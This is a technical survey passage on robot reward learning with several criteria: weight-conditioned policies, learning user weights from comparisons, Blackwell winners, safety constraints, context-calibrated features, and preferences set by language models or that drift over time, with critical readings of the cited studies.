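A weight-conditioned policy avoids this by treating the weights as an input, like a camera image. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, trained one for a simulated robot that looks for objects in a house. It had five criteria: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe. The training went as follows:

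1. At the start of a run, draw five random weights that add up to 1.
2. Give the policy these weights along with what the camera sees.
3. At each step, multiply each criterion's reward by its weight, add up the results, and use the total to improve the policy.
4. Draw new weights for the next run, and repeat for 130 million steps across 10,000 simulated houses.
5. Freeze the policy. From then on, anyone who changes the weights changes how the robot behaves, with no further training.

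The policy can learn to take different actions at the same doorway under different weights. It can also handle weights not used in training by interpolating between those that were.

This simple recipe can fail on a harder task. De Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, trained a wheeled robot to drive past a person and several obstacles. Progress towards the goal and a penalty of 1,000 for a collision always counted in full. The user could adjust the weights for keeping away from the person, arriving quickly and imitating a demonstration. With two versions of the simple recipe, the robot reached the goal on only 45% and 55% of runs, and nearly all the others ended in a collision. With an existing algorithm called PD-MORL, it reached the goal on all 3,300 runs, which covered 33 sets of weights.

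PD-MORL estimates the return on each criterion separately. It also reuses stored experience under different weights, so a run in which the robot was hurrying can help it learn to keep its distance. Parallel simulations each cover a different range of weights, and an extra training term keeps the balance of returns in line with the weights. The comparison with the simple versions doesn't show which of these changes mattered most, because those versions lacked all of them.

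Li and colleagues also estimate each criterion separately. PCHC has one critic, the part that a person replaces in COACH, for each criterion and one for the task itself, and updates the policy using

$$\hat A = \lambda_1 \hat A_1 + \lambda_2 \hat A_2 + \hat A_{\text{task}},$$

where each $\hat A$ on the right is one critic's estimate of the advantage, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the weights. Getting up therefore always counts in full, however the user sets them. The policy also contains five smaller networks spread along the range from one criterion to the other, and the weights determine how much each contributes. When Li and colleagues replaced this fixed rule with a learned one, the hypervolume fell from 314 to 306 for getting up and from 0.20 to 0.14 for walking.

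The robots responded to their weights as intended. With all the adjustable weight on distance, de Heuvel and colleagues' robot kept an average minimum distance of 1.18 m from the person, compared with 0.64 m for a robot trained only to reach the goal without colliding. The policy also worked on two real robots without collisions, but it swerved abruptly around a walking person because it had trained only with people standing still. Li and colleagues switched their humanoid from one extreme of the weighting to the other in the middle of a task, and it carried on without falling. With two criteria, their adjustable policy did about as well as separate policies they trained with fixed weights. In both projects the researchers set the weights themselves, and no users took part.

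### Finding a person's weights

Once the policy is frozen, the robot has to learn only a few weights for each user. Hwang and colleagues tried several ways of learning them. They used a demonstration to infer the weights under which the frozen policy would most probably have taken the same actions. They also used the Bradley-Terry model to fit weights to comparisons between runs. Finally, they asked people to compare groups of runs, where each group was generated from a single set of weights. A group shows the effect of a set of weights more clearly than a single run does, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights.

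| What the person provided | Similarity to experts' weights | Runs matched to the right scenario |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.71 | 56% |
| 50 comparisons of single runs | 0.36 | 55% |
| 500 comparisons of single runs | 0.90 | not tested |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.94 | 65% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.86 | 59% |

The similarity is 1 when the proportions are the same. A robot that asked no questions and weighted all five criteria equally would score at least 0.45, whatever weights the experts had chosen, so 50 ordinary comparisons did worse than asking nothing. Grouping the runs made a large difference without adding any viewing, since 50 pairs and 25 pairs of groups both involve 100 runs.

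The last column shows how often people who read a scenario, such as a sleeping child in the house, picked the run made for it over a run made for another scenario. Guessing would give 50%, and even the best weights reached only 65%, so weights that seem nearly right may produce differences that people can barely see.

Hwang and colleagues assume that a weighted sum with constant weights describes a user's preferences. But a demonstration may contain something that no weights on the listed criteria can express, such as a particular way of approaching a person. De Heuvel and colleagues therefore made resemblance to the demonstration a separate criterion. They trained a policy to imitate the demonstration, then added increasing amounts of random error to its actions. They automatically ranked runs with less error above runs with more, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these rankings to obtain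 the reward. The demonstration was a scripted path on which the robot drove up to the person, circled them at one metre and left. They chose a path that conflicted with the other two criteria so that its influence would be easy to measure. With all the adjustable weight on imitation, the largest gap between the robot's path and the scripted one averaged 0.41 m.

### Learning the criteria from answers

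In most of this work, the designer writes a separate reward for each criterion. A reward for energy use is easy to write, but one for comfort is hard, so some researchers try to learn the separate rewards from comparisons.

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches a set of weights for the criteria to every comparison. The teacher judges which of two clips is better under those weights, so the same pair can get opposite answers under different weights. A robot can learn a reward for each criterion from these answers. A simulated teacher can supply them easily, but a person would struggle to say which of two trips would be better if comfort counted for 0.7 and speed for 0.3.

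*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a separate reward from each of several teachers. This suits criteria that need different expertise. For example, anyone can judge whether a robot picked up a cup, but only an engineer may be able to judge whether its grip will wear out. LEMUR then trains six policies with different weights on the learned rewards, and each person picks the one they prefer.

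In four simulated tasks, including an arm closing a drawer, LEMUR did much better than methods that pooled all the answers into one reward or averaged the learned rewards. But the scoring favoured LEMUR, because each teacher's score came from whichever policy served that teacher best, and a method with only one policy had to use it for both teachers. A fairer comparison is with a method that, like LEMUR, had six policies. LEMUR's hypervolume was about 60% larger than that method's for a hopping robot, but on the other three tasks the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

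LEMUR normally used 3,900 comparisons per teacher, although 260 were enough for adequate policies on one task. The teachers were simulated, and in the main experiments they too answered under stated weights. Adikari and colleagues found that LEMUR could also learn useful compromises without stated weights. Finally, they acted as the teachers themselves, one preferring fast running and the other calm movement. Each answered 200 questions in under half an hour, and one of the resulting policies balanced the two styles. They present this as a proof of concept, since they knew the method well.

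A different kind of answer may help when criteria conflict. The user who couldn't weigh her child's safety against an heirloom needs a button for "I can't compare these". In a master's thesis, Bianconi (2025), in *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, models four answers: A, B, "equal" and "incomparable". With two criteria, let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be A's advantage over B on each. One of his models gives the answers these scores:

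$$\text{A: } \frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}{\sqrt 2}, \quad \text{B: } -\frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}{\sqrt 2}, \quad \text{incomparable: } \frac{|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}{\sqrt 2}, \quad \text{equal: } K.$$

Each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. With $K = 1$, if A is better by 2 on both criteria, the model predicts 82% for A. If A is better by 2 on one and worse by 2 on the other, it predicts 78% for "incomparable".

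Bianconi proves that no model with all the properties he wants has a convex loss, which would keep fitting from getting stuck in a false minimum. This is because the "incomparable" answer has to be likely when A is much better on the first criterion, unlikely when the options are equal, and likely again when A is much better on the second. In his tests on a small grid world, ten repeated fits still reached almost the same error. Simulated experts gave the answers, so how people would use "incomparable" remains unknown.

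### Whether the weights bring back a single number

A sceptic could object that once the user has picked her weights, the robot maximises a weighted sum, which is one number. Vamplew and colleagues point out a related argument by Silver and colleagues, who acknowledge multi-objective methods but regard them as solutions to special cases and prefer the more general approach of maximising a single reward.

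The objection is correct as long as the weights stay the same. If a manufacturer sells a robot with fixed weights, the list of rewards makes no difference to how the robot behaves. The list matters when someone wants different weights, because only a robot with separate rewards can switch to them without retraining.

Separate scores also let the designer use rules that aren't weighted sums. A single Markov reward can't represent such rules except in degenerate cases. But if training uses only weighted sums, the robot learns only the convex coverage set, which contains the policies that are best for some choice of weights. The balanced wheelchair trip isn't in that set, so the passenger still can't choose it. The designer has to build the intended rule into training or into how the robot picks among its policies.

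### Setting a target for each criterion

*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) replaces the weights with a set of acceptable scores. Their method picks from a short list of policies, such as several ways for a car to drive, and can also mix them at random. People compare each pair of policies separately on each criterion.

In Bhatia and colleagues' illustration, policy A is comfortable but slow, policy B is fast but uncomfortable, and policy R uses each half the time. Most people prefer R to A, and most prefer R to B, because R is acceptable on both criteria. This could not happen if preferences for a mixture were the average of preferences for its parts. For example, if 60% of people preferred A to B, only 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 40% = 45% would prefer R to A, where the 50% comes from comparing A with itself. Bhatia and colleagues therefore assume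 averaging only within each criterion, where it is more plausible.

Let $P_j(\pi, \pi')$ be the share of people who prefer mixture $\pi$ to mixture $\pi'$ on criterion $j$. Comparing two mixtures then gives a list of scores, $P(\pi, \pi')$. The designer chooses a target set $S$ of acceptable lists, for example "at least 40% on both speed and comfort", or "at least 30% on each and 90% in total". The Blackwell winner, which takes its name from the mathematician David Blackwell, is the mixture that stays closest to the target against its most difficult opponent:

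$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\pi'} \ \text{distance}\big(P(\pi, \pi'),\, S\big).$$

Say that 70% of people find policy A more comfortable, 70% find policy B faster, and the target is at least 40% on each criterion. Policy A scores 30% on speed against B, and B scores 30% on comfort against A, so each falls 10 points short. An even mixture of the two scores 40% on comfort and 60% on speed against A, and the reverse against B, so it meets the target.

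No weighted sum singles out this mixture. A wins if comfort has the larger weight, B wins if speed does, and every mixture ties if the weights are equal. Bhatia and colleagues prove that, for any weighting, some target set gives the same result, but that some Blackwell winners can't be reproduced by any weighting.

Finding the winner is a convex problem if the target set is convex, meaning that any list of scores halfway between two acceptable lists is also acceptable. Each score changes linearly with the proportions of the mixture, so the distance from the scores to a convex target set is a convex function of those proportions. The largest of several such distances is also convex, so standard software can find the best mixture without getting stuck at a merely local minimum.

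The number of answers needed grows roughly as

$$n \propto \frac{d^2 k}{\varepsilon^2},$$

for $d$ policies, $k$ criteria and an error of $\varepsilon$ in the distance to the target. Five criteria need about five times as many answers as one. Doubling the number of policies takes four times as many, and so does halving the error. Bhatia and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of target sets, no other method can do much better given enough data.

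### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested this by asking 50 people online to compare five simulated driving policies, A to E. For each pair, participants said which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they would choose to ride in.

Policy C, a cautious driver, beat each of the others in the overall vote. It also won under all nine weightings of the criteria that the researchers tried, including one from participants' own ratings of importance and two fitted to the overall vote. But C would have lost to the fast policy B if quickness had received more than about a third of the total weight, with the rest spread evenly over the other criteria.

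The researchers chose two target sets by hand before collecting the data. The first required at least 20% on quickness, 40% on collision risk and 30% on each of the others, and produced R1, a mixture of all five policies. The second required at least 25% on every criterion, and at least 90% for aggressiveness and collision risk combined. It produced R2, which was 65% policy E, an opportunistic driver, and 31% policy C. Another 41 people then compared both mixtures with the original five policies.

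Sixty-six percent of participants preferred R2 to C (one-sided $p = 0.0298$), but 71% preferred C to R1. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the Blackwell winner can outperform both the overall vote and the weightings.

The evidence for this is weaker than the $p$-value suggests, because a win by either mixture would have supported the study's hypotheses. If people had no real preference between C and the mixtures, at least one mixture would do this well about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The same test gives a $p$-value of about 0.006 for R1's loss to C, so the study is stronger evidence that R1 is worse than C than that R2 is better than C.

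The researchers fixed the target sets in advance, so they couldn't adjust them to suit the data. But two sensible targets gave opposite results, and a designer who had not run the second round could not have known which to trust. The published comparisons suggest why the results differed. Policy E alone meets the first target against every other policy, so that target was too loose to single out R1, and 61% of participants preferred E to R1. The second target was much tighter. E narrowly misses the combined requirement against C (86% instead of 90%), and C misses the quickness requirement against B (11% instead of 25%). A mixture of E and C meets both requirements only if C's share is between about 29% and 33%.

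The assumption about averaging within each criterion also looks doubtful. Averaging the first-round answers predicts that 44% of people would find R1 more conservative than C, and that the same share would find R2 more conservative than C. In the second round, the figures were 20% for R1 and 71% for R2. The second round used different participants, which may explain part of the gap. The car also drew a new policy every 18 steps, so it could change its driving style several times in an 80-step scene. People may have judged those changes as well as the policies.

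The study makes it plausible that people sometimes prefer a mixture that an overall vote would miss, but it does not show that a designer who writes a reasonable target will find such a mixture. Bhatia and colleagues leave open how to choose the target automatically.

### When safety belongs in a constraint

A designer can also maximise the expected return on one criterion while keeping the others within limits, as in the constrained problems that Bowling and colleagues describe.

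A safety requirement should be a constraint if no gain in speed or comfort would make up for violating it, or if the person at risk isn't the one who sets the weights. For example, the owner of a delivery robot shouldn't be able to trade a pedestrian's safety for a faster trip. Extra clearance beyond the safe minimum can have a weight, because some users want more of it and others would rather save time.

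*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) treats reaching the goal and avoiding collisions as non-negotiable, while the preferences a user expresses in words affect only the weights on the robot's style.

However, a large fixed penalty is not quite a constraint. In de Heuvel and colleagues' robot, the penalty for a collision equals 20 seconds of the worst possible style score. This prevented collisions in their tests, but the robot passed closer to obstacles when the user put more weight on keeping away from the person. The researchers describe this as accepting a higher risk of collision. Hwang and colleagues similarly did not include finding the object among the adjustable weights, because they assumed that every user would want it. Even so, the robot found the object in 68% of runs when exploring had priority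 and in only 50% when safety did.

With a weight-conditioned policy, a designer can enforce a limit by testing the available settings and removing those that fail. If the humanoid must survive at least 90% of strong pushes, only two of the five settings in the table remain, and the user can choose between them. The guarantee holds only for conditions like those in the test. The designer also has to decide what the robot should do when it can't meet a limit. For example, a robot that must keep a clearance of one metre might stop and ask when it reaches a narrow corridor.

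### Who names the criteria

In nearly all of these projects the researchers chose the criteria, and that choice affects the result before anyone sets a weight. Two of Bhatia and colleagues' five criteria, "less aggressive" and "more conservative", mean nearly the same thing. With equal weights, gentle driving therefore counts for about 40% of the total, and merging the two would reduce that to 25%. Asking people how important each criterion is may not reveal the problem. Participants' average weights were 0.21, 0.19, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.22, all close to equal.

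Methods that learn criteria from answers or demonstrations depend less on the designer's list, but the learned criteria have no names, so a robot can't tell a user in plain words what she is giving up. De Heuvel and colleagues' approach is a reasonable compromise, because the user can adjust named criteria such as distance and time alongside one for how closely the robot follows her demonstrations.

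A designer who needs a list of criteria can start with the reasons people give for their choices, like those Holk and colleagues collected. She can then merge criteria that nearly always produce the same answers, and check whether the rest predict choices she set aside for testing. She should also ask people who will share a space with the robot but won't control it. Someone trying to sleep in the next room would put the noise of the wheelchair's motor first, though the passenger might never mention it.

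## Modelling preferences that change with the situation

A user can agree with every criterion on the designer's list and still want different weights at different times. For example, a user may care about clearance from the stove only when the stove is hot.

A designer who knows why a preference changes can build the cause into the reward by hand. For example, she can multiply clearance by the stove's temperature and put one weight on the product, so that clearance has no effect when the stove is cold and matters more as it heats up. But she has to know that temperature is the cause and guess how its effect grows. She could instead divide the world into a fixed list of situations, as *Contextual Reliability* (2023) does for prediction. Its goal is a model whose error is small even in the worst situation on the list, because a self-driving car may have to rely on different features depending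 on whether there is a pedestrian crossing. But a list containing only "hot" and "cold" doesn't cover a stove that is warming up.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, learn the effect of the situation from the user's answers, one feature at a time.

### A stable preference and a changing feature

They argue that when the stove heats up, the user's preference for safety over speed stays the same, but the heat changes how much distance from the stove contributes to safety. They call this contribution the saliency of the feature.

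Their model has a separate part for each. The weights hold the preference and never change with the situation. Before the robot applies them, it passes each feature through a function that adjusts it to the current state. The result is a calibrated feature:

$$\phi'_i(s) = f_i\big(\phi_i(s),\, s\big), \qquad R(s) = \sum_i w_i\, \phi'_i(s).$$

Here $\phi_i(s)$ is an ordinary measurement such as distance from the stove, $s$ is the full state, and both kinds of feature run from 0 to 1. Each $f_i$ is a small neural network that receives the full state, so the designer doesn't have to tell the robot that heat changes how stove distance matters.

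For their simulations, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues wrote down a true version of the stove function for the robot to learn. If $d$ is the distance and $h$ is the heat, the calibrated distance is 1 whenever the stove is off. Otherwise it is

$$(d+1)^2 + 2(h-1)^2 - 3,$$

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1.

| Distance $d$ | Stove off | Half heat | Full heat |
|---|---|---|---|
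| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the arm can take a direct path that passes the stove at a distance of 0.8, or a detour that passes it at a distance of 1. The direct path scores 1 for directness and the detour scores 0. The user gives calibrated stove distance a weight of 2 and directness a weight of 1.

| Stove | Direct path | Detour | The robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
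| Off | 2×1 + 1 = 3 | 2×1 + 0 = 2 | Direct path |
| Half heat | 2×0.74 + 1 = 2.48 | 2×1 + 0 = 2 | Direct path |
| Full heat | 2×0.24 + 1 = 1.48 | 2×1 + 0 = 2 | Detour |

The robot switches to the detour at a heat of about 0.64, although the weights are the same in every row. If plain distance replaced calibrated distance, the direct path would score 2.6 and the detour 2 at every temperature. Raising the weight on plain distance above 5 would make the detour score higher, but the robot would then also take it when the stove is cold.

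### Asking which state respects a feature better

If the user prefers the detour in an ordinary comparison, the robot can't tell whether she cares a lot about safety in general or the stove is very hot. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore use contextual feature queries, in which the robot shows the user two states and asks in which one it better respects a single feature, given the situation. The user can pick either state or say they are equal.

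For example, the robot might show the arm at a distance of 0.8 from a stove at half heat and again at full heat. The calibrated distance is 0.74 at half heat and 0.24 at full heat, so a user with this preference picks half heat. If the robot shows the arm right above a cold stove and then far away from it, she answers "equal", and the robot learns that distance doesn't matter when the stove is cold.

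The Bradley-Terry model links these answers to the calibrated feature, which takes the place of the reward. Let $P$ be the probability that the model gives to the first state, and let $y$ be 1 if the user picks the first state, 0 if she picks the second and 0.5 if she says "equal". The loss for one answer is

$$\ell = -y \ln P - (1-y)\ln(1-P),$$

and training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lambda \sum_{\text{equal}} \ell + \sum_{\text{all others}} \ell\Big),$$

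plus a small penalty that keeps the network's outputs from growing too large.

For an "equal" answer, the loss is lowest when $P$ is one half, which happens only if the two states have the same calibrated value. But the penalty for giving them different values is small. If the network scores two "equal" states 1 apart, the loss rises by only 0.12, whereas ranking a pair the wrong way round by that margin gives a loss 1.0 higher than ranking it the right way round. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10, which makes the penalties for the two mistakes about the same.

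Next, the robot freezes the calibrated features and asks the user which of two states they prefer overall. It fits the weights to these answers with the same formula. With three features, it has only three weights to find. At this stage, the method worked best when the robot skipped pairs that the user found equal and asked about another pair.

### How many answers the split saves

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tabletop tasks. In each task, a robot arm carried an object near a stove of varying heat. The object was a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. The state had 23 numbers, two of which described the situation, and the robot had to learn which ones mattered. Each task had three features, such as the distance to the stove, the distance to the laptop and the angle of the cup.

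The competing methods learned a shared internal representation from preferences on 1, 10, 25 or 50 training tasks, then fitted each new reward function on top of it. All methods received the same number of questions in advance, 100 when the situation affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. They then learned ten new reward functions, each from a few preference questions. The table shows how often the learned rewards gave the better of two states the higher value after five of these questions.

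| Task | Stove distance varies: calibrated | Stove distance varies: best competitor | All three vary: calibrated | All three vary: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80% | 65% | 81% | 74% |
| Cup | 75% | 65% | 81% | 71% |
| Utensil | 86% | 73% | 79% | 75% |

With five or ten preference questions, calibrated features were 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate when one feature depended on the situation, and 4 to 10 points more accurate when all three did. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needed about a tenth as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy.

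The tenfold saving does not count the questions asked in advance. Suppose both methods ask 100 questions in advance, and each task then takes another 100 preference questions with a competing method but only 10 with calibrated features. The totals for a first task would be 200 and 110. The saving grows as the user teaches more tasks that involve the same features, and after five tasks the totals would be 600 and 150.

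The simulation also suited the method in some respects. The simulated people's preferences were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes. These simulated people answered almost without error, and in the tests with one affected feature, the robot was told which feature it was. However, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues let the competing methods use more flexible reward functions on top of their representations, to give them the best possible chance.

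One failure concerns the example that motivates the method. The robot often did not learn that distance from a stove is irrelevant when the stove is off, or distance from the laptop when the cup is empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to random sampling, which can miss important parts of a continuous range. The simulator drew the heat at random between 0 and 1, so a stove at exactly 0 almost never appeared, yet the true function changes abruptly there. For a full cup, the learned laptop feature gave low values almost everywhere, when it should have risen at the far edge of the arm's reach. A designer can avoid the stove problem by including questions that show the stove switched off.

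### What twelve people taught the robot

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach the robot their own preferences about two features: a utensil's distance from a person and the robot hand's distance from the stove. After 50 practice questions, each participant answered 100 questions per feature. The researchers expected 100 questions to take eight to ten minutes, or about five seconds each.

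Participants then inspected four unlabelled models of each feature on a screen. One was the plain feature, and the other three came from their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. Participants rated how well each model matched their preferences on a scale from 4 to 28, and ranked the four from best (1) to worst (4).

| Answers used | Average rating | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
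| 25 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.8 |

Every calibrated feature scored significantly higher than the plain one, and features calibrated with 50 answers scored higher than those calibrated with 25. Ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers, and for the stove they were identical. A designer could therefore stop at about 50 questions per feature, at least when the situations come in a few distinct steps, as they did here. With four kinds of utensil and eight levels of heat, the robot also avoided the failures that continuous ranges had caused in simulation.

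Before answering, participants described in a sentence or two what they wanted. Of the 12 participants, 6 broadly said that sharper utensils should stay further from a person, and 7 wanted the hand to stay further from the stove as the heat rose. The others gave more specific answers. One wanted a safety zone around the person that no utensil could enter and that grew with the utensil's sharpness. Another wanted the hand to stay out of a circle around the stove however hot it was, and a third made an exception for when the robot was holding a spatula.

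A manufacturer could ship a robot with the common pattern and let each household adjust it, but the study may overstate how common that pattern is. One reviewer sorted the descriptions and put all the vague ones in the same group, so people who wrote "the sharper the utensil the further away" may disagree about how far. The instructions also told participants which part of the situation to think about. Participants judged pictures of the learned features without seeing a robot act on them, so the study shows that people can teach calibrated features, but not that the resulting behaviour suits them better.

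### One reward over the whole state

A defender of scalar reward can object that none of this requires a special model. If the robot's state includes the stove's heat, an ordinary reward function can depend on heat and distance together.

The worked example proves this, because its reward is a single number that depends only on the state. A flexible enough reward over the full state can represent anything that calibrated features can.

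This structure reduces the number of answers the robot needs. Suppose the designer divides distance from the stove and distance from the person into ten steps each, heat into eight and sharpness into four. A reward function that treated every combination separately would need 10 × 8 × 10 × 4 = 3,200 numbers. If heat affects only stove distance and sharpness affects only distance from the person, 80 numbers describe the first feature, 40 describe the second, and two weights combine them. A neural network doesn't need an answer for every combination, but if it is trained only on overall preferences, it has to learn that the stove's heat doesn't affect how far the knife should be from the person. Asking about one feature at a time builds in that separation from the start.

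Calibrated features also transfer to new reward functions. In the simulations, one set of three calibrated features worked for every new reward function in a task, while the competing methods had to train a new representation for each combination of affected features. If the user later cares more about speed, the robot relearns a weight and keeps what it learned about hot stoves.

It is less clear whether calibrated features transfer well to a different room, because the stove, the laptop and the person stood in the same places in all 10,000 states of each simulated task. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* warns that learned rewards can rely on features that merely accompany what people like, and then fail when the two no longer occur together. The paper proposes collecting people's reasons in words and training the reward on aspects of behaviour that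 match them. A feature-specific question narrows the user's answer in a similar way, but the network trained on those answers still receives the whole state and could learn an accidental pattern. The designer can check for this by moving the stove and asking a few of the questions again.

The split between preference and saliency can be wrong. If a user wants the robot to put speed before safety when a child is about to fall off a chair, the situation has changed what she values. The weights in this model are the same in every situation, so they can't represent this change.

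### Choosing which feature to ask about

A robot that needs 50 questions per feature can't ask about everything, but it can use demonstrations to decide where to start. When people care about a feature, they tend to handle it consistently. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this to find features that a teacher may have neglected. Their robot measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares the result with simulated robots that did or didn't optimise that feature. It then tells the teacher which feature it is unsure how to handle, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

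Wide variation in a feature can mean that the teacher doesn't care about it, that she was busy keeping the cup upright, or that her wishes depend on the situation. If she guides the arm wide of the stove in five demonstrations when the stove is hot, and at any distance in five when it is cold, the distances vary a great deal over all ten demonstrations but very little over the five with a hot stove. A designer should therefore compare the variation within each situation before deciding that the teacher neglected a feature.

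In a study with 12 people and a physical robot arm, Merker, Walker and Bobu found that demonstrations improved the learned reward when the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, and slightly worsened it when the robot gave no guidance or only showed its current behaviour. Much of the gain came because the robot knew which feature people had been asked to attend to and could give it more weight in the new demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

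Even with a well-chosen request, the robot can't learn a person's preferences for situations that never came up during teaching. If the stove is off during every lesson, the robot has no evidence about what to do when the stove is on.

### From a spoken wish to a set of weights

People often know perfectly well what their preference depends on, and it would be quicker to let them say so. The navigation system that Sethuraman and colleagues built does this with general-purpose language models. It works in three steps:

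1. A vision-language model looks at the robot's camera image and lists the type of room, the lighting, the objects with rough distances, and whether anyone is present.
2. When the user says something like "keep clear of my path", a language model combines the wish with the scene and writes a rule in plain language. It stores the rule with the conditions under which it applies, and can later change or delete it.
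3. A second language model reads the current scene and the stored rules and produces four weights between 0 and 1, for taking a short route, keeping away from objects, keeping away from people, and speed.

The weights then go to a weight-conditioned policy, which steers the robot. The language models never control the wheels, because they are slow and their output sometimes includes things that aren't there. The user can read and correct the rules, which she can't do with preferences encoded in a neural network.

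Sethuraman and colleagues tested the steps separately. On 70 indoor photographs, the vision model they chose, Gemini 2.0 Flash, named the right room 98.6% of the time but found only 53.6% of the objects. In 27 scenes with hand-written target weights, the best language model, Mistral Large 2.1, was off by an average of 0.10 per weight, and the worst by 0.44. Sethuraman and colleagues present these figures as a snapshot, and the models are now old.

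They also asked 24 people to state wishes for four scenes and rate the rules that two language models wrote from those wishes. The two models' rules averaged 6.35 and 6.08 out of 7 for clarity. Participants never saw a robot act on the weights, so the ratings show only that they found the rules clear.

The robot was tested in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs for each setting. When the preference was to keep away from people, the robot's average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 m in the office, from 1.42 to 2.01 m in the kitchen, and from 0.94 to 1.23 m in the supermarket. When the preference was to move more slowly near people, its speed in the office fell from 0.23 to 0.09 m/s.

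When asked for an efficient route in the kitchen, the robot took a shorter path (2.96 m instead of 3.26 m), but its average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s. At those averages, the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14, which would not have helped someone who asked for efficiency because she was in a hurry. The robot also stayed further from the person, so the other weights may have changed too.

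The system is also slow. It takes about 9.6 seconds to describe the scene and 3.3 seconds to produce new weights. At its normal speed in the supermarket, the robot travels 2.6 m in that time, which is more than the length of the whole test route. The steering policy keeps running and still avoids collisions, but a person who steps into view may be gone before the robot adjusts to them.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, writing about language models, divide the error in a learned preference into choosing the wrong context and judging wrongly within the right one. This distinction can help a designer work out why such a system misbehaves. If the robot passes too close to someone, it may have failed to detect her, or it may have detected her but set the weight on keeping its distance too low. Better rules for setting the weight would fix only the second fault. Sethuraman and colleagues expect errors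 of the first kind when a model wrongly reports that a person is present or absent, and suggest having several models check each other.

For the stove, the best choice depends on what the robot can sense. A person can teach a rule such as "stay away from the stove when it's on" in one sentence, but a camera image may not show whether a stove is hot. With calibrated features, the robot can use a temperature sensor and learn how the required distance grows with heat, though this takes 50 questions.

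### Preferences that drift

Some changes are not visible in the scene. A user may be in a hurry today, or she may have got used to the robot and no longer mind it passing close by.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a user called Kate. On the first day, the robot asks what she likes to drink, and she says Coke. On the second day it brings her a Coke, but she is sleepy and explains that she prefers tea when she feels that way. On the third day it brings her tea, but her taste has changed to coffee. The robot is wrong on the second day because the situation has changed, and on the third because her preference has drifted. If Kate had said only "no, tea" on the second day, the robot couldn't have told which of these had happened and might have brought her tea every day. It could have found out by asking whether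 the correction applied always or only then.

Asking before acting doesn't detect a change in preferences, because the robot doesn't ask when it is confident of the answer. Liang and colleagues prove that if preferences change even once, a robot that never learns from corrections can make mistakes in proportion to the number of tasks. If it updates its memory after the first mistake following each change, the number of mistakes is limited by the number of changes, however many tasks it performs. The proof assumes that a correction reveals the right action and that the user always gives one.

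In the test, 40 simulated users asked a robot to fetch or put away things at home or in an office. The robot stored what it learned about each user as short notes. Halfway through, every user's preferences changed.

| How the robot learns | Success before the change | Success after the change and relearning |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Accepts corrections afterwards | 67.9% | 68.3% |
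| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the robot that only asked questions did worse than one with no memory, because it relied on its old notes and had stopped asking. Language models played the users, so the figures provide little evidence about how patiently real people would correct a robot.

It is usually better to keep all of a user's answers and look for a date or situation at which they change than to make old answers count for less over time. Suppose a user answers two questions a week and each answer counts half as much with every week that passes. The robot then never has more than 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 answers' worth of evidence, which is too little to learn even a few weights well. Fading also discards preferences that will return. If a user hurries every Monday, the model needs to include the day of the week, because her answers from one Monday will count only half as much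 by the next.

Hurry can also change within a single task. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) studies a person and a robot carrying something together, and treats the person's stubbornness as varying over time. The researchers showed 20 people videos of a robot leading along different paths and recorded whether and when they would take over. They used those moments to estimate how sensitive each person was, so the robot could predict when to give way.

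If the robot takes the user's weights as an input, she can tell it that she is late. But *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) warns that a wrong preference can become a safety issue, because it may affect how much force the robot applies. Likewise, if a user in the stove example is in a hurry and doubles the weight on directness, the direct path past a stove at full heat scores 2×0.24 + 2 = 2.48 and beats the detour. The designer should therefore set a minimum distance from a hot stove as a constraint that the weights cannot override.

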